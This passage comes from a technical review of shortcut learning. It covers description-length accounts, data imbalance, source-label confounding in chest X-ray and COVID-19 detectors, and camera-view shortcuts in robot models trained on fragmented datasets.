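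They attribute the gain to which errors train each part of the network. In a shared network, errors about colour change the weights that the shape classifier depends on, whereas in theirs, those errors leave the first layer for shape unchanged. A shared network also has to represent colour to name it, so the shape classifier can easily use colour too. The coverage thresholds that Uselis and colleagues report may therefore be partly due to their use of a shared network, and separate networks might need fewer combinations.

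Other changes in design made less difference. Uselis and colleagues tried many versions of a vision transformer and found no general advantage over the ResNet-50. On coloured digits, the transformer was better at 40% coverage (71.0% against 66.0%) and about equal at 80% (94.5% against 95.1%). On the irregular shapes at 92% coverage, it was clearly worse (66.0% against 80.1%). Sethi and colleagues also compared designs, but only on single attributes. For values outside the training range, a convolutional U-Net was better than their transformer at drawing the right number of objects but much worse at drawing the right angle.

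Results on pretraining conflict. Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse on new combinations than networks trained from scratch, whereas Uselis and colleagues found that pretrained models did better. This may be because Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train the whole network on the biased data, while Uselis and colleagues kept the representation fixed and trained only a classifier. Similarly, in the texture experiments by Park and colleagues, networks trained as a whole followed the shortcut more than classifiers on fixed representations did. But Uselis and colleagues also used larger models with more varied training data, which could explain the difference instead.

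Using separate networks may not remove the shortcut either, because the network responsible for shape still receives the whole image, including its colour. If every colour occurs with only one shape, that network can still learn to identify shape from colour. Camposampiero and colleagues say that their design encourages independence between attributes but does not guarantee it.

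## Does more data of the same kind help?

More data of the same kind can make a model stop relying on a shortcut, but only if some of the examples contradict it. New data then adds more cases that the shortcut misclassifies, and training may eventually favour the intended rule. If no examples contradict the shortcut, new images fit it as well as the old ones did. This is why quadrupling the data helped so little when Uselis and colleagues trained networks on fully confounded data.

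More data can also do harm, because a network with enough of it may replace the intended rule with a more complicated one that fits the training sources better but fails elsewhere. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives both effects from one formula.

### The cost of a rule in bits

Their account applies the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best explanation is the one that describes the data in the fewest bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, and the sender must transmit the labels. The sender can first describe a rule that predicts labels from images, then send only what the receiver needs to correct the rule's predictions. A more accurate rule needs fewer bits for corrections but may take more bits to describe.

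For a rule p and N training examples, the expected total is

J(p, N) = L(p) + N · E[−log₂ p(y | x)].

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, which doesn't depend on N. The other term is the average number of bits needed to encode a label, multiplied by the number of labels. Encoding a correct label takes 0.07 bits if the rule gave it a probability of 95%, and 4.3 bits if the rule gave it 5%. If the labels are partly random, some of these bits are unavoidable, but that number is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect which rule has the smallest total.

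Write c(p) for the average cost per label. A complex, accurate rule q becomes cheaper than a simple rule p once N exceeds

[L(q) − L(p)] / [c(p) − c(q)].

Suppose two illustrators drew the squares and circles and paired colours with labels in opposite ways. In this invented example, one illustrator drew 85% of the images. About 5% of the labels are wrong, but the colour still matches the given label under that illustrator's pairing. A model could use colour alone, use shape alone, or recognise the illustrator from the pen strokes and then read the label off the colour. The last rule, which infers the environment (here, the illustrator), fits the data best because it also reproduces the wrong labels.

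| Rule | Training labels it gets right | Fixed cost (bits) | Cost per example | Total for 1,000 | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 100 | 0.6 | **700** | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Shape | 95% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,300 | **4,000** | 31,000 |
| Illustrator and colour | 99% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,100 | 11,000 | **20,000** |

The cheapest rule changes at two dataset sizes:

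N_min = (1,000 − 100) / (0.6 − 0.3) = 3,000,

N_max = (10,000 − 1,000) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 45,000.

With fewer than 3,000 examples, the colour rule gives the shortest total description of the data. Between 3,000 and 45,000 the shape rule does, and Marty and colleagues call this range the *robustness window*. Above 45,000, the rule that identifies the illustrator gives the shortest description.

These limits depend on the mix of data. If both illustrators drew equally many images, colour alone would not help predict the label, and the colour rule would need 1 bit per example. N_min would then fall to 900 / 0.7, or about 1,290, and N_max would stay the same. With the original mix, if the illustrators signed their drawings, the third rule might take only 1,500 bits to describe. It would start to need fewer bits in total than colour at 2,800 examples, before shape did, so shape would not be the best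 rule at any dataset size.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Each image belongs to one of two environments, which pair colour and label in opposite ways. In some versions, the rightmost column of pixels contains a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels drawn from a set specific to the environment. A network that has memorised all the patterns can identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour.

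They tested the two limits in separate versions of the task.

| | Version for N_min | Version for N_max |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the larger environment | 75% | 50% |
| Labels that agree with the digit | 100% | 85% |
| Labels that colour alone predicts | 75% | 50% (chance) |
| Watermark patterns per environment | None | 50 |
| Predicted change | From colour to digit | From digit to watermark |

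To predict when the change would happen, they needed the length of the shortest description of each rule, which nobody can compute for a neural network. They estimated it by *prequential coding*, which measures how quickly a network learns. For each feature, they made a copy of the data and randomly shuffled all the other features, so that a network could learn only from that feature. They trained networks on larger and larger parts of this copy and recorded how well each one predicted the next block of labels. The estimated length is the total excess loss before the network reaches its final performance.

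For example, suppose a network uses 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 100, and 0.1 bits after that. The excess over 0.1 bits per label is 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 130 bits. A feature that the network learns from fewer examples has a smaller excess. Marty and colleagues also included partly learned versions of each rule, such as one that recognises only the rough outline of a digit, because a network could end up learning those instead.

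They then trained new networks on the original data at many dataset sizes. They measured how much each network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. In the version without watermarks, networks trained on small datasets relied mainly on colour, while those trained on larger datasets relied on the digit. In the version with watermarks, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes, then declined as the networks relied more on the watermarks. Networks trained on datasets near the peak size were therefore more robust than those trained on larger ones.

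Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison while varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. As predicted, noisier colours made the networks switch to the digit earlier, and more patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks changed more gradually than the formula implies, and used both features at dataset sizes near each switch.

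### How far to trust the account

The correlation is impressive, but it comes from one semi-synthetic task and a small network with two hidden layers. Because the two limits were tested in different versions of the task, no experiment showed a network moving from colour to digit to watermark as one dataset grew. The framework also assumes that competing rules use separate features. In a photograph, a network can combine a poor view of the bird with a good view of the background, so there may be no clear point at which one rule replaces another.

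The measure of complexity is open to the same doubt as Scimeca and colleagues' explanation, because it is based on how easily the same kind of network learns each feature. The predictions are still useful and could have turned out wrong, but this makes them weaker evidence that networks behave like ideal compressors.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, examine a closely related estimate. They prove that it is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of a trained network, but only for networks that fit their training labels well without memorising them too closely. Networks memorise small datasets more easily, so the estimates may be least reliable there. In their experiments on ordinary image classification, the estimate still had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

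*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports a similar trade-off in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It compares a predictor that memorises the training tasks with one that generalises. The memorising predictor nearly always has the lower training loss but is more complex, and the balance between loss and complexity predicts which of the two a transformer learns. Wider networks memorised more readily, as if the penalty on complexity were weaker for them. The dataset size at which a model changes rules therefore depends on the network as well as on the data.

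### Exceptions, empty cells and memorising

The formula also shows how the benefit of more data depends on exceptions. The table below uses the original squares and circles, with correct labels, and the same invented fixed amounts of 100 bits for the colour rule and 1,000 for the shape rule. The shape rule makes no errors, so it needs no additional bits per example. The table shows how many examples it takes for the shape rule to need fewer bits in total than the colour rule.

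| Images where colour matches shape | Cost of colour per example (bits) | Dataset size at the switch | Exceptions in that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 1,920 | 192 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 3,140 | 157 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 11,140 | 111 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 78,900 | 79 |
| 100% | 0 | Never | – |

The required dataset grows about 41-fold from the first row to the fourth, while the number of exceptions in it falls by more than half. A developer who can collect exceptions directly may therefore need only a few hundred new images instead of tens of thousands. If there are no exceptions, colour still takes 900 fewer bits, however large the dataset becomes.

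A combination of features may be missing from a sample only because it is rare. If one image in 10,000 is a blue square, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, but a million images will contain about 100. Collecting more data from that source will eventually provide evidence against the shortcut. It won't if the source never produces the combination, as when a laboratory films each task from only one camera angle.

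Even when exceptions exist, a network may memorise them and keep the shortcut, as on Waterbirds. Memorising would save an ideal compressor few bits, because listing the exceptions takes about as many bits as correcting the errors. Large networks seem to memorise more easily than this suggests. In simulations with 3,000 training examples, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had lower average error but higher error in the worst group. The increase in worst-group error disappeared when they removed the spurious feature. So the invented numbers above can't be used to estimate how many exceptions a real network needs to drop the shortcut.

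### When a more imbalanced training set did better

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a case where replacing some exceptions to the shortcut with examples that fit it improved performance. If exceptions are what count, this should have made performance worse. They kept the training set at 16,384 examples and changed only the mix, so their result is about the share of exceptions, not the quantity of data.

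Each example is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label says whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. It gives the right answer in a share r of the training examples, and the rest are exceptions. At r = 0.5 the shortcut is no better than guessing, and at r = 0.9 there are still about 1,640 exceptions. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads (the parts that select which numbers to use). They counted a run as successful if, at any check, the model correctly classified all 2,048 test examples, which were all exceptions. The table gives the share of successful runs out of 30.

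| Transformer | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Imbalance kept the single-layer models relying on the shortcut but helped the two-layer ones. Chou and Hoang call their proposed explanation *shortcut saturation*. At r = 0.9, the networks learned the shortcut almost immediately and became confident on the majority examples. As in Phase II of the XOR model, those examples then contributed little to the gradient, while the exceptions kept contributing a lot. In 23 of the 30 runs with two layers and two heads, accuracy on the exceptions later rose to 100%. The rise began after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data. Accuracy on the majority stayed close to perfect.

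The gradient measurements support only part of this explanation. At the end of training, the gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the majority in the smallest model, and 16.8 times as large in the largest. But Chou and Hoang measured both gradients on sets of equal size, while at r = 0.9 the training data hold nine majority examples for each exception. At a ratio of about 9, the two groups therefore contribute equally large gradients in total. In the smallest model these gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, so they nearly cancelled and the model stayed where it was. The higher ratio in the largest model varied widely between runs and was measured after most of them had succeeded. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational and leave direct interventions to future work.

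Another possible explanation is that the task itself is hard to learn from balanced data. When five numbers are random, knowing four of them does not help predict whether the sum is odd or even, so a network has very little to start from. The two-layer models that failed at r = 0.5 had not learned the shortcut either. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar difficulty with odd-or-even tasks on strings of bits. A network with one hidden layer failed completely when the bits were evenly distributed, but solved the task perfectly when the distribution was biased so that each relevant bit correlated with the label.

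In Chou and Hoang's task, the shortcut may provide that starting point, because telling whether one number is odd is a step towards telling whether a sum is. Their measurements fit this explanation. They scored how well the output of the attention heads separated odd from even numbers, with a highest possible score of 0.87. In the largest model at r = 0.9, the score was already 0.80 when reliance on the shortcut peaked, compared with 0.29 with balanced data. Detecting grass is not a step towards recognising a cow, so the benefit may not carry over to shortcuts that have nothing in common with the intended rule.

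A version with three classes gave a similar result. The label was the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number, which matches the label a third of the time by chance. The largest model succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none when it was right 33% of the time, and in 90% when it was right half the time. The shortcut helped about as much when it was right less often than chance as when it was right more often. In both cases it carries information about the label, which it does not do at chance level.

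A network with partial information of this kind doesn't always learn the full rule. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) found that training on biased bits reveals which bits matter, but that ordinary fully connected networks still make errors on evenly distributed bits.

Chou and Hoang's other experiments show further limits to the result. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the largest model succeeded in all ten runs even with balanced data, so imbalance could not improve its success rate. In a three-class task based on the largest number, the best model had a single layer and succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with at most 27% for any two-layer model. Success was also often temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the largest model reached 100% at r = 0.9, but 15 of them later went back to following the shortcut almost entirely.

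Image experiments have generally found the opposite. On coloured digits, *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) reports that worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell as the correlation between colour and label strengthened. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) varied the link between age and gender in CelebA photographs, from equal numbers of old and young men to eight times as many old men, with the reverse for women. Accuracy on young men and old women fell as the imbalance grew.

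The milder claim that a training set need not be perfectly balanced has better support. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for many training mixes of four groups, testing it on equal numbers from each group. Balanced training data gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%, including some that were substantially imbalanced. The calculation leaves out memorisation and the order in which a network learns features, but in experiments on variants of Waterbirds they also found many imbalanced mixes that matched or exceeded the balanced one.

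## When does adding new sources of data create a shortcut?

Adding a new source of data creates a shortcut when the sources differ both in how often each answer occurs and in something visible that reveals where an example came from. Suppose two hospitals pool their chest X-rays. One treats more pneumonia patients than the other, and each uses its own X-ray machine. The traces each machine leaves in its images then predict pneumonia in the pooled data, even though they are useless for diagnosis within either hospital, where every image has the same traces.

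A short calculation shows exactly when this happens. Take two equally large sources, and suppose that the core factor u and the irrelevant factor v are independent within each one. Every probability in the merged data is the average of the probabilities in the two sources, and a little algebra gives

p(u, v) − p(u) p(v) = ¼ [p₁(u) − p₂(u)] [p₁(v) − p₂(v)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions in the two sources. The left-hand side is the bias in the merged data. It is zero for every combination only if the sources have the same distribution of u or the same distribution of v. Two hospitals with very different machines can therefore pool their images without creating this correlation, provided that pneumonia is equally common in both.

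### COVID-19 detectors

The bias is greatest when each source supplies examples with only one label and looks different from the others. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes this problem in systems that several groups had reported as accurate detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The disease was new and images of infected patients were scarce, so many training sets took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. A network could then label every image correctly by recognising which collection it came from. This is the table of squares and circles with two empty cells, with collection in place of colour. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School.

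DeGrave and colleagues built a network representative of those in dozens of published studies and made small changes to it to produce hundreds of models to audit. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, accuracy dropped on new datasets. They then used techniques for explaining a network's decisions and concluded that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. They add that researchers have collected CT scans and images of other diseases in the same way.

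They also warn that a good score on external data doesn't prove that a model uses the relevant pathology. If the positive and negative images in the external test set also come from separate collections, some of the same clues may work again.

Combining data from several institutions does not always create a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tests COVID-19 datasets with classifiers that respond to image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can tell positive from negative images, the property is a potential shortcut. Both properties predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists compiled. Neither did in three datasets that medical professionals curated, two of which combine data from several institutions. The test covers only these two properties, so the datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

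### Adding a second hospital

In most merged datasets, every source contains every label and only the proportions differ. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested whether this milder mismatch matters, using four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays each. For every pair of collections, they trained a network on one, then on both, and tested it on both. Six pairs, two possible starting collections per pair and nine diagnostic labels gave 108 settings.

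Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding data from the second hospital lowered it in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though the added data made the training data more like the test data. The share rose to 51% when the total number of training images was held constant, so some of the benefit of adding a hospital in the first comparison came from having more images.

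Even a weak correlation between source and label can lead to these losses. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% of those in the NIH collection. If the two supplied equal numbers of images, knowing an image's source would reduce the uncertainty about its pneumonia label by only about 0.015 bits, or 6%. In the worst-case COVID-19 datasets, knowing the source removes all uncertainty about the label.

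To check whether the networks used the hospital as a clue, Compton and colleagues divided patients by whether a rule based only on hospital would classify them correctly. If pneumonia is more common at hospital A, such a rule is right about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones. In 37 of the 47 settings with a loss, adding the second hospital raised accuracy on the patients who fit the rule and lowered it on the others. Better recognition of disease would not explain the drop. In 44 of the 47 settings, the worst group was one that the rule gets wrong.

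A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal representation of every network trained to detect disease, even for pairs of hospitals that the network had never trained on. The same representations gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on disease. Networks trained to identify an X-ray's collection were 99.4% accurate using only the central 128 by 128 pixels and 73.0% accurate using only the central 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing. Cropping away labels and metal tokens at the edge of an X-ray would therefore not hide its source.

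Adding data from other hospitals almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) but often lowered it for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so the network gains more from identifying the hospital. Accuracy also tended to fall more when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. The shortcut may not be the only cause of this trend, since a network trained on a smaller share of sick patients may diagnose disease less often at every hospital. Worst-group accuracy was low enough for this to matter, with a median of 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia.

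Zech and colleagues (2018) had earlier found that training on data from two hospitals improved average accuracy on a test set from both. The two results are compatible, because a hospital shortcut can improve predictions for most patients while worsening them for the groups for which it gives the wrong answer.

### When balancing fails

According to the formula at the start of this section, making the disease equally common at both hospitals should remove the correlation. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy images from the hospital where the disease was rarer. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had done harm, but in 14 of the 47, training on a single hospital was still better.

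Balancing also has a drawback, because it discards images. It reduced worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital's data had helped. When the researchers held the number of training images fixed, the share of settings in which balancing lowered worst-group accuracy fell from 27% to 16%.

Lost data are therefore not the whole explanation. After balancing, the hospital alone no longer predicts disease, but it may still affect how a model should read an image. Suppose a grey patch can come either from fluid in the lung or from one hospital's machine. If the model cannot tell which machine took the image, it will find too much disease at that hospital and too little at the other, even if disease rates are equal. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that balancing can fail when the shortcut feature cannot be fully determined from the input. In their experiments,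 balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital was also hardest to identify from the representations for atelectasis, with 93% accuracy compared with 99%. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only one disease.

### Fragmented robot data

Large robot datasets combine data from many laboratories, each with its own robot, cameras, room and tasks. The main example is Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues instructed three robot models trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, which is a task that occurs only in another part.

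To see how the collection could cause this, they analysed 27 of its parts. They represented the first image of each episode as a list of numbers and measured the distance d between pairs of images. Their diversity score for a part is

1 / average of e^(−t d²),

where a larger t makes only very similar images count. If all the images are nearly identical, the average is close to 1 and so is the score. If they are far apart, the average is small and the score is large. The parts of OXE scored far below common image datasets. Even DROID, which its makers designed for diversity, fell short by several orders of magnitude.

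A similar score for pairs from different parts measured how far apart the parts are. Images from different laboratories were seldom very different, because most show a robot at a table, but they were also seldom very similar. Only 165 of the 182,158 distinct written tasks occur in more than one part, and most parts contain fewer than ten tasks. Xing and colleagues use the term *fragmentation* for this combination of little variation within parts and little overlap between them.

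The same problem can arise within one laboratory's data. In one OXE dataset from Berkeley, people moved about in the background while the team recorded different tasks, so the background changed along with the task. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, each scene has its own tasks. In a third, Language Table, only the lighting changed now and then, and the tasks did not change with it, so the lighting does not help predict the task.

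### Why variety within each source is not enough

Xing and colleagues analysed fragmentation with the factor model and normalised mutual information introduced earlier. Suppose we merge two equally large sources that share no tasks and no camera views. Within each source, the task u and the view v are independent.

The task then reveals the source, and so does the view. Naming one of two equally likely sources takes one bit, and the factors share nothing else, so I(u; v) = 1 bit. The total uncertainty about the task consists of one bit for the source plus the average uncertainty within the sources:

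H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)] / 2,

and H(v) has the same form. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sources, the normalised mutual information is

2I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

The next table evaluates this for sources in which all tasks are equally common, and all views too.

| Tasks and views in each source | C | Normalised mutual information | Mutual information | Filled cells |
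|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 view | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 2 of 4 |
| 2 tasks, 2 views | 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 8 of 16 |
| 8 tasks, 8 views | 12 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 128 of 256 |

The normalised value falls because the merged data contain more total uncertainty. The link between view and task is as strong in the last row as in the first, and half the cells are still empty. Adding more sources of this kind strengthens the link. By the same argument, m sources that share no views or tasks have log₂ m bits of mutual information between view and task and fill only 1/m of the cells.

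Variety within the sources can still change what a model learns. In the first row, the view alone identifies the task. In the last row, eight tasks are possible for a given view, so the robot needs its instructions. It could still use the view to rule out the other eight tasks, just as the networks used colour to rule out some of the shapes.

To remove the link, the sources must overlap. Xing and colleagues give a second formula for this case, an upper bound on the normalised mutual information:

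(4 − K) / (C + 4 − K).

K adds up how often each source uses tasks that the other also has, and does the same for views. It ranges from 0, when the sources have no overlap, to 4, when they share every task and view and the bound is zero.

This bound requires shared values to be equally common in both sources, a condition the proof leaves out. Suppose one source has 95% squares and 95% red images, while the other has 5% of each, with shape and colour independent within both. The sources share every value, so K = 4 and the bound is zero. But the merged data contain 45.25% red squares, 45.25% blue circles and only 4.75% of each mismatched combination, so shape and colour have about 0.55 bits of mutual information. Hospitals are a practical example, since they all have both sick and healthy patients but in different proportions. The shortcut depends on how much the sources' proportions overlap,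 as in the formula at the start of this section.

That formula also supports Xing and colleagues' advice to hold unimportant factors constant across sources. If every laboratory used the same camera position, the robot could not infer the task from the position, but it would also have no training with other positions.

### Tests with simulated robots

Xing and colleagues tested their account on LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. In all ten tasks, the arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting position differs between tasks and is named in the instruction. The training data had two parts, each with its own starting positions and range of camera angles. At test time, the researchers swapped the two ranges of camera angles. A robot that relies on the camera angle then reaches for a place where the bowl stood in the other part of the data, although the only bowl in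 the scene is elsewhere.

People watched recordings of the tests and scored each attempt. They gave a 1 if the robot tried the wrong task that matched the camera angle, a 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded, and a 0.5 if the case was unclear. The average score is the *shortcut degree*. The researchers compared three models: Diffusion Policy, which uses only images; MiniVLA, a small model that uses images and instructions; and π0, a larger model of the same type as MiniVLA. They trained the first two from scratch and adapted a version of π0 that had already been trained on large robot datasets.

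In all three models, the shortcut degree fell when each part of the training data covered a wider range of camera angles or when the two ranges were closer together. Success on the swapped combinations rose from zero, but only after the shortcut degree had begun to fall, so the robots stopped attempting the wrong task before they could complete the right one. Adding starting positions also helped MiniVLA and π0 but not Diffusion Policy, probably because Diffusion Policy receives no instructions. Because the researchers chose each model's settings to span the range where its behaviour changed, the tests show the direction of these effects but not how much variety a real dataset would need.

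More variety did harm when it introduced a new correlation. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. With two viewpoints and five tasks for each, the viewpoint provides one bit of information about the task. With ten viewpoints and one task for each, it provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is enough to identify the task. The second dataset covers 10 of 100 possible combinations, compared with 10 of 20 in the first, although it is five times as diverse when measured by the number of viewpoints.

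How much the sources differ may also matter. In a linear model like the one that explained simplicity bias earlier, Xing and colleagues show that moving the sources further apart in one factor makes the first training steps for that factor proportionally larger. In OXE, the images differ more between laboratories than the instructions do, which could be why the models followed the images. Xing and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis and did not identify which correlations the models trained on OXE used.

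### A third object as a bridge

The real-robot experiment used one arm and two cameras. A bag of tissues and a bag of snacks lay on the table. In training, the instruction to move the tissues always came with the left camera, and the instruction to move the snacks always came with the right camera. There were 20 demonstrations of each. Xing and colleagues adapted π0 to these data and tested it with the cameras swapped.

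They then tried two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed with both cameras. The other used an image generator to show each original demonstration from the opposite camera's viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

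The experimental details list 10 trials per condition, so two swapped pairings make 20 trials per row. This fits the reported rates, which correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows are roughly 6% to 44% and 51% to 91%, so the gain from the third object is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two remedies, 15 successes against 11, could easily be chance. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

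The third object did not fill the empty cells. With three objects and two cameras, the data covered four of the six combinations, and the tests used the missing two. The robot could have kept the shortcut for the two original objects and followed the instruction only for the third. One possible reason it did not is that the new object shows what changing the camera does when the task stays the same. If the model's representation is additive, as in the experiments on colours and shapes, it can work out the tissues as seen from the right:

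u(tissues, left) − u(third, left) + u(third, right) = u(tissues, right).

Xing and colleagues call such data a "bridge" between the sources. They did not compare it with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of filming from both cameras. However, extra demonstrations of the original tasks would not have contradicted the shortcut.

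Generated views fill the missing cells, but with imperfect images. A related method cuts objects out of one recording and pastes them into scenes from another. With π0, it lowered the shortcut degree from 1.0 to 0.68 in the simulator and from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot. For these tests, the researchers report only how often the robot followed the shortcut, not how often it completed the task.

### Do the same data always produce the shortcut?

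Later robot studies confirm that overlap between sources matters, but they also show that the model and its training make a difference.

*LangForce* (2026) compares a robot model that receives instructions with one that sees only images, on four sets of LIBERO tasks. In three of the sets, each scene has only one task, but in the fourth, called Goal, several tasks share a scene.

| Task set | Images and instructions | Images only |
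|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A high score on the first three sets is therefore poor evidence that a robot follows instructions. The image-only model also reached a training error similar to the full model's on two large real-world datasets, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. *LangForce* takes this as a sign of visual shortcuts. The result shows that images alone predict most recorded movements, but some of that is legitimate, because once an arm is moving towards an object, the image shows what it is about to do.

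*When Listening Becomes Easier* repeats the LIBERO viewpoint test with seven models at three distances between the camera angles. It finds the shortcut in π0 again and in several other models. But SmolVLA, a much smaller model, showed no shortcut behaviour at any distance. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language component with PaliGemma, the one used in π0, the resulting model was more prone to the shortcut than any other SmolVLA variant. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average score on general benchmarks, also often acted according to the camera angle and seldom succeeded. So fragmented data makes a shortcut possible, but whether a model learns it also depends on the model.

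The researchers blocked information from either the image or the instruction at one layer at a time to find out where the models differ. In the three models they examined, visual information shifted the planned action towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers, but in models prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or even in the wrong direction.

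A model can avoid the shortcut and still fail at the task. A version of SmolVLA without earlier training on robot actions also avoided it, but only the version with that training had some success at all three distances.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar LIBERO test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Their basic model never completed the instructed task when they swapped the views, and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. Their method has the model predict a representation of the near future that stays the same when the camera, lighting or background changes. It raised the success rate to 0.58 and lowered the shortcut degree to 0.05.

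The method learns from recordings with artificially altered views, so some of the gain could come from more varied data. Kim and colleagues control for this in another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting and background and adds image noise. Two models of the same design, trained on the same altered recordings, had almost equal success rates in the original scenes (82.0% and 81.6%). Under the changes, the model with ordinary training averaged 38.2% and the one trained with the new method averaged 69.1%. Two models can therefore benefit very differently from the same varied data. However, LIBERO-Plus mainly tests unfamiliar appearances rather than swapped pairings, so it measures general robustness to visual change more than reliance on one shortcut.

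### Can a measure of diversity show which sources to add?

Developers would like to know before training whether a new source will help. Shen, Raji and Chen studied this in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), using 1,500 intensive-care stays from each of 12 hospitals to predict which patients would die. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is chance. Adding records from one hospital raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

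Differences in patients' age, sex and race, and in the death rates of these groups, had no significant correlation with how well a model carried over from one hospital to another. How easily a classifier could tell the two hospitals' records apart was a better predictor. Its correlation with how well the model carried over was −0.30, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation but was enough to rank hospitals in a case study. For one hospital, AUC was 0.842 with its own data, 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals and 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar.

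This agrees with the idea that a recognisable source is risky, but it is weaker evidence for shortcuts than the X-ray experiments. Shen and colleagues tested only on the original hospital and did not check whether the models used the source to make predictions. Data from dissimilar hospitals might also do harm because the same measurements mean different things there. The losses also depended on the model. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with the three least similar hospitals added. Worst-group accuracy changed inconsistently, probably because the groups were small. Adding the most similar hospitals raised it from 58.3% to 83.3% at one hospital but lowered it from 75.0% to 50.0% at another.

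Measures of diversity within a dataset seem less useful. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, compared several on PadChest, one of the four X-ray collections in the earlier study. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) using five training sets: the full collection, only men, only women, and only images from each of the two scanners. Most measures that used only the training images or patient data did not correlate with AUC. A measure that compared the training images with the test images did better, but requires the test data. A measure of how much the radiology reports varied in meaning also ranked the training sets well, although its values were identical to two decimal places. With only five training sets, none of these correlations is reliable.

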